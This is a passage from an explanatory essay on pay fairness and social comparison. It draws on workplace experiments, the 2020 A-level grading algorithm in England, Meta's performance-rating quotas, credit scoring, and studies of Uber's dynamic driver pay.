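Games on the last day support this. Each team built a tower out of cardboard, pens and other materials, and every member earned the same amount for each centimetre. The unequal teams' towers were about 17% shorter. When there was a visible reason for the pay differences, though, unequal teams built towers as tall as anyone else's. In two-player puzzles, men from unequal teams did worse with their own teammates than with men from other teams. The men earned money for themselves in these games and the firm gained nothing,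 so they were not just getting back at their employer.

### Unfairness, or news about one's prospects?

A worker who learns what a colleague earns also learns something about what she might earn herself. If Ruth finds out that Daniel gets $40 more for the same job, she may conclude that the warehouse can afford to pay her more too. If workers reason this way, badly paid people should be pleased to discover that their colleagues earn more. Dube and colleagues cite several non-experimental studies in which people with relatively low pay were more satisfied or less likely to quit, although other studies found the opposite.

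At the University of California, low-paid people became less satisfied, which counts against this explanation in its simple form. Card and colleagues thought the result supported the idea that people dislike earning less than their colleagues, but did not rule out the alternative. An employee might expect a higher salary in future and still be unhappy with her present one. She might also dread having to argue with her boss for a raise. In that case, she would be reacting to her prospects, but a survey would show the same result.

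Cullen and Perez-Truglia (2018), in *How Much Does Your Boss Make?*, tried to separate the two explanations by giving people information about both colleagues and managers. They surveyed 2,060 employees of a large bank in Southeast Asia, about 54% of those they invited. The employees guessed the average salary of people in their own position and in a particular managerial position. The researchers then randomly chose who would see the average salary of five people from either group.

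The employees' guesses about their managers' pay were off by 28% on average and usually too low, while their guesses about their peers' pay were off by 11.5%. These errors allowed researchers to measure how beliefs about pay affect work. Suppose two employees both underestimate their managers' pay by 20%, and only one of them sees better figures. She will usually raise her estimate. Over many such pairs, the average difference in how the two later work can be attributed to that change.

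Over the next three months, employees who came to believe that their peers earned 10% more worked about 9.4% fewer hours and sent about 4.3% fewer emails. They were also 2.3 percentage points more likely to leave the bank. When they came to believe that their managers earned 10% more, they worked about 1.5% more hours and sent 1.3% more emails. The estimate of how peers' pay affects hours is rough because it comes only from headquarters staff, and the true effect could be anywhere from close to zero to about twice as large. But emails and sales show the same difference in direction between peers and managers.

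Employees seem to have worked harder when they learned that managers earned more than they had thought because they hoped to earn that much themselves one day. Those who raised their estimate of a manager's salary by 10% expected to earn about 1.7% more themselves in five years, but hardly any more in one year, when few could hope for that promotion. The extra effort also came mainly from people who thought the manager's job was within reach, though the difference between them and the others was not statistically significant. Learning that a boss earned more than expected had no clear effect on employees' satisfaction with their own pay or on whether they thought the bank's pay differences were too large.

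Managers in the survey typically earned between about two and seven times as much as the employee, while peers' pay was usually within 16% of the employee's own. So employees minded small pay gaps with their peers but tolerated much larger ones with their managers. They may not have compared themselves with their managers, or they may have thought that managers contributed more. Cullen and Perez-Truglia could not tell which. Both explanations fit Adams's theory, since a manager could be a poor referent or one with high inputs.

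The effect of learning peers' pay is harder to interpret. People who learned that their peers earned more tended, if anything, to expect higher pay themselves, so they do not seem to have become discouraged about their future at the bank. But good news can make people work less. Someone who expects to use her colleagues' salaries to bargain for a raise has less need to work for a promotion, and she may start looking for a job elsewhere if she realises that people like her are worth more. These reactions would explain shorter hours and more departures even if nobody felt unfairly treated.

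They would not easily explain why the same employees also became less satisfied with their pay and more likely to think pay differences at the bank were too large, though both effects fell just short of the usual standard of statistical significance. The results from the bank also only partly support the idea that being behind matters more than being ahead. News about peers' pay had this uneven effect on departures, but Cullen and Perez-Truglia found no clear sign of it in effort, where they might have missed a moderate difference.

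Worries about the future are a less likely explanation for the results at the American retailer and in the Indian factories. At the retailer, peers' raises did not predict a clerk's own later raises, and Dube and colleagues found that, even under cautious assumptions, learning about future pay could explain at most 20% of the effect on leaving. In India, the men had a one-off contract with a fixed end date, and managers had told them there would be no more raises. Men in unequal teams still gave up about 9% of their possible earnings by staying away from work. Even if they thought the employer would not hire them again, that gave them no reason to turn down the wages on offer.

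The Indian workers reacted least to low pay when they could see how much more their teammates produced. If low pay had discouraged them by showing that they were bad at the job, they should have reacted most strongly in that case. Unfairness therefore explains more of the evidence on colleagues' pay than prospects do, while prospects explain more of the evidence on managers' pay.

A higher salary at the top can motivate only people who have some chance of getting it. Cullen and Perez-Truglia point out that drivers for ride-hailing apps cannot expect to be promoted to management, so learning what the managers earn would give them no reason to work harder.

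## How does a scoring system change who is compared with whom?

University of California staff who searched the salary database chose whose pay to look up, and could decide what might justify a difference, such as a colleague's longer service. With a scoring system, the designers decide much of this before anyone sees a result. They choose which inputs count, how heavily each one counts, whom a person is ranked against, and whether anyone can see the ranking.

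### Four decisions

Suppose the warehouse's bonus program counts parcels and scanning errors. Ruth also trains new packers, and Daniel has his forklift licence, but the program gives no points for either. Managers overlook things too, but Ruth can argue with a manager about her own case. The program ignores training for every packer until somebody rewrites it.

The designers also have to decide how many parcels a scanning error should cancel out. Here, packers get one point for every eight parcels and lose either half a point or a whole point for each error:

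| | Parcels | Errors | Score, half a point per error | Score, one point per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 576 | 2 | 71 | 70 |
| Daniel | 608 | 8 | 72 | 68 |

Daniel ranks higher under one rule and Ruth under the other, although the work is the same. Both rules are defensible, and the scanner data can't show which is right. The Royal Statistical Society made this point in a statement quoted by UnHerd, saying that any statistical algorithm "embeds a range of judgments and choices".

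Ruth's 71 still doesn't tell her whether she has done well. That depends on the reference population, the set of people against whom the system ranks her. Suppose a bonus goes to the top quarter of each pool:

| Ruth's pool | Packers below her | Packers above her | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 other packers in her warehouse | 40 (80%) | 10 | Bonus |
| 500 other packers at the company's busiest sites | 200 (40%) | 300 | No bonus |

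In her own warehouse, Ruth learns that she does better than most people, and she gets a bonus. In the larger pool, the same week's work puts her in the bottom half. That alone is not inequity in Adams's sense, because his rule makes it fair for the 300 people ahead of her to get more if they really contribute more. She will feel cheated if she thinks they owe their scores to lighter boxes or newer scanners. She will also feel cheated if Daniel also scores 71 but stays in the smaller pool, because he then gets a bonus and she doesn't, for work that the program counts as equal.

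The reference population need not be Ruth's referent. She may ignore the 500 strangers and keep comparing herself with Daniel. But the pool still determines her bonus, which is one of the things she and Daniel will compare.

The company can keep the ranking to itself, tell each packer only her own rank, or show everyone's ranks on a screen. If Ruth cares about her standing, her rank is an outcome even when no money depends on it. If the ranks are public, Daniel can see hers too.

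### England's 2020 A-level grades

Many students in England take A-level exams at 18, and universities offer places on condition of certain grades. The grades run from A* down to E, with U for ungraded. In March 2020 the government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic and directed Ofqual, England's exam regulator, to find another way of awarding grades without letting results rise excessively.

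Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains that, for each subject, teachers estimated the grade each student would most likely have achieved and ranked the students from strongest to weakest. Ofqual trusted the rankings more, because research suggested that teachers rank students more accurately than they predict grades, which they tend to overestimate. In larger classes, the exam boards therefore didn't use the estimated grades. They calculated how many of each grade the class should get and assigned them in the order of the teachers' ranking.

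Ofqual works through an example with a class of 35. Over the previous three years, 42.7% of the school's students in the subject had got a B or better. The next step was to check whether this year's class was stronger than earlier ones, judging by their GCSEs, the exams students take at 16. Nationally, students with GCSE results like those of the earlier classes would get a B or better 38.3% of the time. For results like this year's, the figure was 43.7%. Ofqual added the difference to the school's record, but scaled it by 0.89 because GCSE records were available for only 31 of the 35 students:

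42.7% + 0.89 × (43.7% − 38.3%) ≈ 47.5%

That comes to 16.6 students out of 35, so 17 get a B or better. The same calculation for every grade gives:

| Grade | Earlier students (89) | This year's students (35) | Places in the teachers' order |
|---|---|---|---|
| A* | 6 | 3 | 1–3 |
| A | 11 | 5 | 4–8 |
| B | 21 | 9 | 9–17 |
| C | 28 | 11 | 18–28 |
| D | 13 | 4 | 29–32 |
| E | 6 | 2 | 33–34 |
| U | 4 | 1 | 35 |

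The 17th student gets a B and the 18th a C, whatever grades their teachers estimated. The last student gets a U, largely because a few students in earlier years got one. Finally, the exam boards adjusted grade boundaries across the country to bring the national results into line with predictions, which could change the grades of students near a boundary.

A student's own GCSE results only helped to set how many good A-level grades her class received, not which students got them, so in effect she shared the credit for her results with her classmates.

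### Classmates and strangers

This method kept students in order within each school, so nobody could get a lower grade than a classmate whom the teachers had ranked below her. It gave no such guarantee for students at different schools. If nobody at a school had got an A* in chemistry for three years, and that year's class had much the same GCSE results as earlier ones, the formula gave the class no A* grades. Its best chemist would get an A at most, unless the national adjustment raised her grade. An equally good chemist at the school in Ofqual's example could be one of the three students with an A*.

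Ofqual's chair, Taylor, wrote in *Written statement from Chair of Ofqual to the Education Select Committee* that Ofqual had been concerned about bright students in schools with historically low results, and that this problem affected about 0.2% of young people's grades. Ofqual couldn't tell in advance which of these grades were wrong, and relied on appeals to correct them.

For most students, a school's record was a reasonable guide to their grades. When Ofqual tested the method on 2019 results, leaving out schools with fewer than ten students in a subject, it predicted more than 90% of grades to within one grade in 51 of 55 subjects. But Ofqual assumed in these tests that teachers would rank their students correctly, and a student can lose a university place over one grade.

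In a normal year, students across the country sit the same papers and examiners mark them to a common standard. Just before results day in 2020, Cuthbert (2020) complained in *A-Levels 2020* that students were competing with their schoolmates for a limited number of grades, a number that depended mainly on earlier students' results. A student's grade therefore depended most on the work of her classmates, whom she knew well, and of former students she might never have met.

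Ofqual protected private candidates from the competition between classmates. These are students who enter an exam through a school that may not have taught them. There was concern that teachers might rank them too low to save the good grades for their own pupils. Ofqual therefore calculated a class's grades without private candidates and fitted them into the rank order afterwards, so that they could not take a grade from anyone else.

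### Why small classes did better

A school's record says little about a class of four, since one unusually good student can change it completely. Ofqual therefore used teachers' estimates for very small classes, the statistical method for large ones, and a mixture in between. It measured size by a kind of average (the harmonic mean) of this year's entry and the total entry in the earlier years. For a school with eight students this year and 24 over the previous three years, the size is

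1 / (0.5/8 + 0.5/24) = 12

Below 5, only the teachers' estimates counted, and above 15, only the statistics did. Between those limits, the weight of the teachers' estimates fell steadily from 1 to 0. At a size of 12 it is

(15 − 12) / (15 − 5) = 0.3

so the number of each grade depends 30% on the estimates and 70% on the statistics.

This was a sensible way to handle unreliable data, but it favoured students in small classes because teachers' estimates were high. If every student had received the estimated grade, 37.7% of A-level grades would have been A or better, compared with 25.2% in 2019. In Latin, where 72.4% of schools had classes small enough to avoid any statistical adjustment, the share of grades at A or better was 19.7 percentage points above Ofqual's prediction. In psychology, where only 8.3% of schools had such small classes, it was 0.5 points above.

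Small classes were also more common in private schools. The share of grades at A or better rose by 4.7 percentage points in private schools, 2.0 in comprehensives (state schools that don't select by ability) and 0.3 in sixth-form and further education colleges, which tend to be large. Taylor told the committee that Ofqual had known small classes would benefit but couldn't find a solution. Taylor said standardisation still reduced private schools' overall advantage, compared with using teachers' estimates for everyone.

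### Why Ofqual withdrew the grades

Students received their results on 13 August. Of 718,276 A-level grades, 39.1% were lower than the teachers' estimates, 58.7% were the same and 2.2% were higher. This means about 281,000 estimates were lowered, nearly all by a single grade. Four days later, Taylor (2020) apologised in *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* and announced that students would get the higher of the teachers' estimate and the calculated grade.

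Overall results had risen slightly since 2019, but many students were probably hurt by the comparison with the grade their teachers had put forward. In the statement to the committee, Taylor wrote that nothing could make up for "the feeling of unfairness" when students got a different grade from the one they and their teachers believed they could achieve, without a chance to sit the exam. This fits Folger's theory of resentment well. The students could easily imagine a better result because a teacher had written it down. The procedure seemed unjustified, and there was little hope of a remedy, because schools rather than students had to appeal and an autumn resit would come too late for most university courses.

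The Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence* (2021) emphasizes a comparison between groups instead. It identifies the perception that the method disadvantaged poorer students as a key cause of public dissatisfaction, although the regulators' analyses had found that gaps between groups did not widen. Both explanations are plausible, but neither comes from a survey of students whose grades were lowered. However, England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland all used different models and abandoned them within weeks, which suggests that fixing a detail such as the small-class rule would not have saved England's model.

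Teachers' estimates did not satisfy everyone either. Bhopal and Myers (2022), in *The impact of COVID-19 on A Level exams in England*, interviewed 53 students whose exams the government had cancelled. Many said they would rather have sat the exams than depend on what their teachers thought of them. White students and those at private schools were more satisfied with the arrangements than students from ethnic minorities. The interviewees were volunteers, so they may have had stronger views than most, but their objection is reasonable because students cannot easily check a teacher's opinion and some teachers are more generous than others.

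That difference in generosity was Ofqual's best argument for standardising grades. Two equally good students should not get different grades because one has a stricter teacher, and a university choosing between them needs a common measure. Scoring can provide one, as when a national exam lets a student from an unknown school show that she is as good as anyone from a famous one. A comparison within her school could not show this. Ofqual applied a common formula, but students at different schools had no common exam that summer, so the formula had to rely on their schools' past results. The decision to award the higher of the two grades meant that no student got less than the teacher's grade, but it also let students keep any advantage they had gained from generous teachers.

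### Does it help to show people their rank?

The teachers' rankings were decisive in England, but students did not automatically see their own rank. Cuthbert noted that schools might refuse to reveal a student's rank if doing so would also reveal something about others. Many employers do tell workers how they compare with their colleagues, hoping to make them work harder.

Telling people how they rank can lower their performance. *Rank Incentives*, by Barankay, reports a three-year experiment that varied whether 1,754 furniture salespeople were privately told how their sales ranked. They had all seen their ranks before the experiment, and they earned commission on their own sales, so rank had no effect on their pay. Those who stopped seeing their rank sold about 11% more, and the change came entirely from men. The salespeople could sell several brands, and those who ranked lower than they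 had expected tended to switch their effort to other brands. This resembles Adams's prediction that people reduce their inputs when the return is disappointing, but the salespeople seem to have moved their effort to brands where being measured was less embarrassing.

People can also be uncomfortable coming out ahead. In an experiment at a sweater factory, Ashraf (2021) gave some workers their ranks privately and made others' ranks public. Private ranks did not change average productivity, but public ranks lowered it. The workers who slowed down were those who outranked their friends, and they did so only when ranks were public. Ashraf concludes that they wanted to show their friends they fitted in. Adams might have counted this as advantageous inequity, but workers who felt guilty about being ahead should have slowed down under private ranks too.

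Other studies have found that comparisons raise performance. In 2010 Ghazala Azmat and Nagore Iriberri reported that grades at a Spanish high school rose by about 5% in a year when students could see how they compared with the class average. The following year, Jordi Blanes i Vidal and Mareike Nossol reported that warehouse workers at a German wholesaler became almost 7% more productive when the firm began telling them how their pay and productivity ranked. Neither study randomly assigned people to receive the information, so something else may have changed at the same time. However, the effect in Germany was long-lasting, so brief enthusiasm is unlikely to explain it.

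*Invoking Social Comparison to Improve Performance by Ranking Employees* notes that rank information has helped students who earn piece rates but harmed employees. The German workers are an exception, since they also earned piece rates. People's expectations about their rank may matter more than whether they are students. Someone who learns she is close to the top third has a target, while someone who learns she ranks much lower than she thought may put her effort elsewhere. Barankay's salespeople did better when they saw both their rank and the sales needed to reach the top 10%, 25% or 50% than when they saw only their rank, but no better than people who saw neither.

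All these studies measured performance, not perceived fairness. A packer may speed up because she dislikes being ranked 40th and still think the ranking is rigged, or slow down even though she thinks it is accurate.

### Ranking with a quota

The choice of reference population matters much more when a ranking decides who keeps a job. In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook, announced that it would dismiss about 5% of its staff as low performers. Some of those dismissed said publicly that they had previously received good reviews. In May, Business Insider reported that Meta had sent a memo telling managers of teams of 150 or more to rate 15 to 20% of their people as below expectations, up from 12 to 15% the year before.

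In a team of 200, that means 30 to 40 people instead of 24 to 30. At least some of them could have received a higher rating for the same work a year earlier. Managers made these judgements rather than software, but the quota works much like the fixed number of grades for each class in England. The quota treats every large team as having about the same share of weak performers, so an engineer in an unusually strong team may get a worse rating than an equally good engineer elsewhere, just as a strong student could in a school with a poor record. She also has a reason to see her teammates as rivals.

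### Groups whose members never meet

Students in England knew their classmates, and Meta's engineers at least know their teams, but with many other scores, people have no idea who else is in their group. The sociologists Marion Fourcade and Kieran Healy argued in 2013 that this creates a new kind of social division. They built on Max Weber's idea that people share a "class situation" when their position in the market gives them similar chances in life. They proposed that credit scores and similar tools create "classification situations", in which a person's category affects what she can buy and how much she pays for it.

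Suppose a bank charges Ruth 14% interest because of her credit score, while borrowers in the next band up pay 9%. On a $10,000 loan repaid after a year, that costs her an extra $500. Thousands of people are in the same position, but they live in different places, do different jobs and have no reason to know they have anything in common. The foundry workers Sayles studied could see the other trades in their factory and press their demands together, but Ruth cannot find the other people in her band. Nor can she find the people just above it, who would be the most informative referents because their records are almost the same as hers. She is more likely to compare her loan with her sister's, although their finances may be quite different.

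Fourcade and Healy also argue, most fully in their 2024 book *The Ordinal Society*, that scores make people's positions look like the result of their own behaviour. If Ruth accepts this, she may blame herself for the 14% and never ask whether the bands are fair. This account of how scoring could prevent a grievance from forming is persuasive but theoretical, and it doesn't establish whom borrowers compare themselves with.

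The A-level grades show that people scored by a formula can sometimes find others in the same position. Students all over England got their results on the same morning, could ask their teachers what had gone wrong, and learned from the news that the formula had lowered 39% of teachers' estimates. They were protesting within days. By contrast, a borrower usually learns her interest rate alone, and a driver whose app sets a separate price for each trip usually sees only his own prices.

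## What happens when people cannot see what others were given?

Ride-hailing drivers used to be able to check their pay with a calculator. Uber, whose app connects passengers with drivers, paid them by time and distance and kept a fixed share of the fare. In Britain that share was 20% and later 25%, as Binns, Stein and colleagues recount in *Not Even Nice Work If You Can Get It* (2025). Suppose, with invented rates, that a fare is £2.50 plus £1.25 a mile and 15p a minute. For a six-mile trip that takes 20 minutes:

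Fare: £2.50 + (6 × £1.25) + (20 × £0.15) = £13.00

Driver's share: 75% × £13.00 = £9.75

If one driver got £9.75 for such a trip and another got £8, they would know something had gone wrong. They might still earn different amounts in a week, but they could trace the difference to their hours, trips or luck.

Uber gave up this formula in stages. Worker Info Exchange International's *Has Uber's dynamic pay cut into your livelihood?*, a campaign page for a lawsuit against the company, says that from 2020 Uber fixed a price before each trip in Britain, the Netherlands and other European markets. In early 2023 Uber introduced "dynamic pricing" in London, and by summer it covered the whole UK. The passenger's price and the driver's pay now vary separately. Uber calculates both for each trip from the route, the time, the chance of a cancellation and other factors it doesn't disclose. GBH's *Uber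 and Lyft are fighting minimum wage laws* (2024) says that both companies dropped the time-and-mileage calculation in the United States in 2022.

A driver now sees a single amount for a trip and decides whether to accept it. The companies say this helps drivers choose trips, and knowing the pay in advance is useful. But drivers have no formula to check the amount against. Uber also removed the passenger's fare from British drivers' weekly reports and barred drivers from asking passengers what they had paid. Since December 2024, it has shown drivers its average share for the week, but not its share of each trip.

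### Paying people what they will accept

In *On Algorithmic Wage Discrimination* (2023), the law professor Veena Dubal uses the term "algorithmic wage discrimination" for the practice of paying people different hourly wages for broadly similar work. Firms set these wages using formulas that keep changing and detailed data on things like location, demand and each worker's behaviour. The word "discrimination" comes from "price discrimination", in which a seller charges each customer as much as that customer will pay, and the practice need not involve race or sex.

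Suppose Ruth and Daniel drive for Uber. Daniel would take a certain trip for $9 because his rent is due, while Ruth would refuse anything under $12. A company that doesn't know their minimums has to offer $12 to be sure that either will accept. If it can estimate each driver's minimum, it can offer Daniel $9 and keep the other $3. Daniel then gets a quarter less than Ruth would for the same work because he needs the money. Under Deutsch's rule of need, that would be a reason to pay him more.

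Dubal's definition also covers much less sinister differences, such as any driver earning more on a busy Friday night than on a quiet Tuesday. It also covers how work is allocated. If Ruth and Daniel both get $10 for any short trip, but the app sends Ruth three an hour and Daniel two, she makes $30 an hour and he makes $20, even though Uber pays them the same rate per trip. Dubal is cautious about the claim that firms tailor pay to what each person will accept, writing only that the practice "may function akin to" price discrimination.

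The argument draws on several years of fieldwork among drivers who were organising for better conditions. Such fieldwork is good evidence of how unpredictable pay affects people, but drivers can't tell a researcher what is in a formula they have never seen. NHPR's *When your boss is an algorithm* (2023) reports that a Lyft representative called the paper biased and said it relied on cherry-picked data. In the same interview, Dubal pointed out that unequal pay in an ordinary workplace usually has a reason, such as seniority, experience or skill. On an app, the most experienced and hardworking driver might be earning the least, and nobody would know. Dubal therefore wants a ban on the practice, one that workers cannot waive.

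### What 258 drivers' records show

Binns and colleagues, at Oxford, obtained some of the missing information through data protection law. People in Britain can use this law to demand a copy of the data a company holds about them. With help from Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that represents gig workers, 258 UK drivers shared their Uber records, which covered more than 1.5 million trips between 2016 and 2024.

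| | Before dynamic pricing | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay, counting time spent waiting for a job | £22.20 | £19.06 |
| Hourly pay, not counting that time | £37.01 | £35.91 |
| Uber's share of the fare, mean | 25% | 25% |
| Uber's share of the fare, median | 25% | 29% |

The pay figures compare the year before the change with the year after, adjusted for inflation but without deducting costs such as fuel. Pay fell by 14% if waiting counts as work and by 3% if it doesn't, so most of the loss came from longer waits. In most months since 2023, the drivers spent more time waiting for jobs than carrying passengers.

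Drivers who suspected that Uber was taking more were right, although its average share had not changed, as the company said. The amount Uber kept for each hour a driver spent on trips, before its other costs, rose by 38%, from £8.47 in 2020–22 to £11.70 in 2023–24. This is possible because Uber now takes a larger share of expensive fares. For example, if it takes 10% of a £10 fare and 40% of a £40 fare, its average share is 25%, but it keeps £17 of the £50 total, or 34%.

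Binns and colleagues looked at the 114 drivers with records for the years before and after dynamic pricing began. Of these, 93 earned less per hour afterwards and 21 earned more. The two groups had earned similar amounts before the change and then moved apart. Binns and colleagues treat this as a rise in inequality. They may be right, but sorting drivers by whether their pay rose or fell would make the groups move apart even if pay changed only by chance. A better test would be whether they moved further apart than groups sorted the same way in earlier years.

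The drivers were also volunteers, and people with complaints about Uber may have been more likely to sign up. Binns and colleagues acknowledge this, and say they cannot separate the effects of dynamic pricing from other changes at the time. For example, drivers told them that many new drivers had joined, which would lengthen everyone's waits under any pay system.

### Is the pay tailored to the driver?

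The Oxford data cannot show whether Uber tailors pay to individual drivers, but they limit how much tailoring there can be. Binns and colleagues tried to predict the pay for each trip from more than 60 facts about it, such as distance, duration and time of day. They measured accuracy with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. A model built on 2021 trips scored 0.84 on 2022 trips, but one built on 2022 trips scored −54 on 2023 trips.

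The team interprets this collapse to mean that drivers could no longer rely on what they had learned about which trips paid well, but some of it may come from the data. A model built on 2017 trips still scored 0.79 on 2023 trips, and in 2022 Uber seems to have changed what one of its fare records meant.

The models built and tested on trips from the same year are more informative about tailoring. In these, the features of the trip explained 86% of the variation in pay in 2022, 86% in 2023 and 89% in 2024, so they explained at least as much under dynamic pricing as before. If Uber adjusts offers to the driver, the adjustments are probably small compared with the differences between trips, though they could still add up over a year. The models also take each driver's trips as given, so they would not detect any tailoring of who gets which trips.

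### Phones on a table

Drivers have put their phones side by side to compare what they are offered. In 2023, two brothers who drove for Uber sat in the same room with their apps open and filmed the results. According to NHPR, the app showed them nearly identical jobs but offered one brother slightly more pay.

A larger test followed in 2024, when the media organisation More Perfect Union and the driver website The Rideshare Guy brought seven drivers together in West Hollywood. Gardner, in *Here's What Happened When We Put 7 Uber Drivers In the Same Room*, reports these results:

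| | Uber | Lyft |
|---|---|---|
| Length of test | about 45 minutes | about 15 minutes |
| Rides offered to more than one driver | 46 | 32 |
| Rides with unequal offers | 29 (63%) | 31 (97%) |
| Average gap when offers differed | $0.12 | $1.54 |

At 12 cents a trip, a driver who did 100 trips a week and always got the lower offer would lose only $12 a week. Sergio Avedian, one of the organisers, argued that such small amounts matter to Uber because a penny on each of its 2.7 billion trips a quarter would come to $27 million.

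In these tests, drivers in the same place got different offers for the same ride, so pay doesn't depend only on the trip. That doesn't prove the companies adjusted the offers to the person. Two phones on a table can report slightly different locations, and an offer may change in the seconds between reaching one phone and the next. A company may also be testing prices at random. Uber told NHPR that drivers of electric cars get an extra $1 a ride, but that is too much to explain a typical gap of 12 cents.

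Uber's gap between the highest and lowest offers was 7 cents when two drivers got different offers and 15 cents when more than three did. Chance alone would produce this pattern, because the highest and lowest of several random numbers are usually further apart than two random numbers are.

Knowing whether the same drivers kept getting the lower offers would reveal more. If the differences between two drivers are random, each should get the lower offer about half the time. Out of 20 unequal offers, either driver would get the lower one at least 18 times in only about one in 2,500 such tests. Gardner's figures show how often offers differed, but not who got the lower ones. Even if one driver got the lower offer every time, testers would have to find out why. They could ask some drivers to reject most offers for a few weeks and others to accept nearly all of them, then put the phones side by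 side again and compare the offers.

Uber denies tailoring drivers' pay. It told NHPR that it "does not personalize fares to individual drivers" and doesn't consider their acceptance rate, total earnings or past trips when it calculates fares. But in February 2024 its chief executive told investors, in a passage quoted by Binns and colleagues, that the company was focusing on "offering the right trip at the right price to the right driver". He also spoke of targeting trips at drivers according to their preferences and behaviour.

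These statements could both be true, because Uber's denial covers only fares, while Dubal's definition also covers who gets the work. Uber could offer every driver the same pay for a given trip and still use drivers' records to decide who sees it. But the phrase "the right price to the right driver" suggests that the price depends on the driver.

### Do drivers who accept more get less?

The economist Jyotsana Kala (2026), in *Algorithmic Wage Discrimination*, looks for tailored pay in data on American Uber drivers' trips. Kala uses difference-in-differences, which compares the change in pay in places that switched to the new pay system with the change in places that had not. Suppose, with invented figures, that average pay for a trip rises from $15 to $16 under the old rates but stays at $15 where Uber has switched. If pay would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both places, the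 new system cost drivers $1 a trip.

Kala finds that the switch lowered average pay per trip and widened the differences between drivers. Pay fell more for drivers who rarely rejected offers, as one would expect if Uber had learned who would accept less. The switch also shortened drivers' waits and lowered passengers' fares, so the new system may have benefits that would be lost under a ban. The work is preliminary, and the size of the effects isn't settled.

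The same pattern could have another explanation. The new system also let drivers see the pay before they accepted a trip, so selective drivers could now turn down low offers. Suppose Ruth and Daniel both get offers of $8, $12 and $16 for three similar trips. Daniel accepts all three and averages $12 per trip. Ruth rejects the $8 trip and averages $14. If the pay had been hidden, she could not have known which trip to reject. Pay per trip has become more unequal, and Daniel, the less selective driver, averages less, although both got the same offers. To rule this out, researchers need data on the offers that drivers turned down as well as the trips they completed.

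In the Oxford study, however, drivers whose hourly pay held up after the change tended to accept slightly more offers than those whose pay fell. The findings seem to conflict, but both could be true, because a driver who accepts nearly everything may get less for each trip but spend less time waiting unpaid. Good evidence shows that drivers sometimes get different offers for the same ride, but the evidence that the difference depends on what Uber knows about them is only suggestive so far.

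### Suspecting what one cannot see

Adams defined inequity by what people perceive, so a pay gap that nobody perceives cannot cause inequity. If Daniel gets 12 cents less than Ruth for the same trip and never finds out, then under the theory he has no reason to resent it. A firm that hides pay should therefore hear fewer complaints. The University of California experiment fits this prediction, because low-paid staff became less satisfied after an email told them how to look up colleagues' salaries.

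But people can also believe in a gap they cannot see, and in Adams's theory that belief is enough to make them feel unfairly treated. Fifteen drivers met Binns and colleagues to discuss their data. One said he had turned down two trips, then got no more offers for a while and wondered whether the system was ignoring him. Another said of Uber, "They want to hide how much commission they are taking from you". This driver took the missing figure as a sign that something was wrong. All fifteen belonged to Worker Info Exchange, so they may have been more suspicious than most drivers.

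These drivers talked more about what Uber took than about what other drivers got. One asked a passenger what she was paying and learned that it was £64, while he was getting £32. In Adams's theory, the Other can be either a third person or the other party to an exchange, so a driver who knows nothing about his colleagues' pay can still compare himself with the company. Uber has made that comparison harder too, but a driver can still make it if a passenger tells him the fare.

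Drivers can also compare their pay with what the old formula would have given them. That comparison is central to a lawsuit that Worker Info Exchange International has filed in Amsterdam for drivers in seven countries (Richardson, *Uber faces collective action over dynamic pay*, 2026). Oxera, a consultancy hired by the claimants, estimated that dynamic pay had cost affected UK drivers an average of £5,300 a year since 2021. Uber has categorically rejected the allegations, according to MLex's *Uber faces GDPR lawsuit over AI pay algorithm* (2026). Folger's theory fits this grievance better than Adams's ratio does, because drivers can easily imagine what they would have earned under the old rates and have had no explanation that satisfies them.

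People therefore still compare themselves with others when pay is hidden, but less accurately. Some drivers will feel cheated when they have lost nothing, and others will think they are doing fine when they have lost out. Even employees at the Southeast Asian bank misjudged the pay of peers they worked alongside, and drivers have much less information. Drivers know neither what others earn nor why, while the Indian factory workers who reacted worst to unequal pay knew what their teammates earned but not the reasons for it.

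In 2021 Silvia Milano, Brent Mittelstadt, Sandra Wachter and Chris Russell called a similar problem in online advertising "epistemic fragmentation". Each person sees only the adverts aimed at them, so somebody who gets only expensive loan offers cannot tell that a neighbour is getting cheap ones. They argued that making consumers more aware of targeting would not solve this, because even a sophisticated consumer is vulnerable when isolated from others. They also doubted that regulators could easily monitor the adverts from outside, since the harm often depends on the circumstances of the person who sees them.

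The first argument applies well to drivers. Daniel may have read everything Dubal has written and still not know whether his $9 offer was low. But drivers are less isolated than the audience for an advert, because they know who their colleagues are, meet at airports, use the same forums and watch the same videos. They lack an easy way to turn scattered experiences into evidence. The seven drivers had to stop work and sit in one room to compare 46 rides, and the Oxford study needed two years and help from an organisation that knew how to make hundreds of legal requests.

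### Is an unseen inequality still a wrong?

Whether drivers feel wronged is a different question from whether anyone has wronged them. The philosopher Joel Feinberg's 1974 distinction between non-comparative and comparative justice helps here. Non-comparative justice concerns what somebody is due regardless of how others fare. A judge who knowingly convicts an innocent man wrongs him, and would wrong him just as much if she convicted every other innocent man too. Comparative justice concerns how one person's treatment relates to another's. If two children behave equally well and their father gives only one of them a present, the other has a complaint, even though neither was owed a present.

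Many complaints about pay by algorithm don't depend on comparison with other workers. Dubal describes Amazon delivery drivers who lost bonuses because cameras in their vans penalised them when other cars cut them off. That was unjust to each driver whatever the others got. The same is true if a company pays somebody less than the legal minimum or breaks a promise about its rates. Seeing another driver's pay might help to expose such treatment, but the difference in pay isn't what makes it unjust.

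The 12-cent gap is different because neither driver has an obvious right to a particular price. In Matthew's parable of the workers in the vineyard, a landowner hires some men at dawn for a denarius and others an hour before the end of the day, and pays them all a denarius. When the first men complain, he replies that he has given them what they agreed to. A driver who challenged Uber over its cut told Binns and colleagues that he got a similar reply, that he had seen the price and accepted it. This is a good answer to the charge of breaking an agreement, but it doesn't explain why someone else should get more for the same work or the same pay for less work.

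The men in the vineyard could complain because the landowner paid the latecomers first, in front of everyone. If he had paid everyone in sealed envelopes, the others would have gone home content with the same pay for the same work. The envelopes would have changed the arrangement's perceived fairness, but it is hard to see how they could have made it just if it was unjust in the open.

One might reply that the pay gap wasn't unjust when it was visible either. Uber could end the inequality between Ruth and Daniel by cutting her offer by 12 cents, which would cost her money and do nothing for him. If Daniel doesn't know about the gap, he feels no resentment that the cut could relieve. It seems strange to say he was wronged if the wrong can be removed without making him better off in any way.

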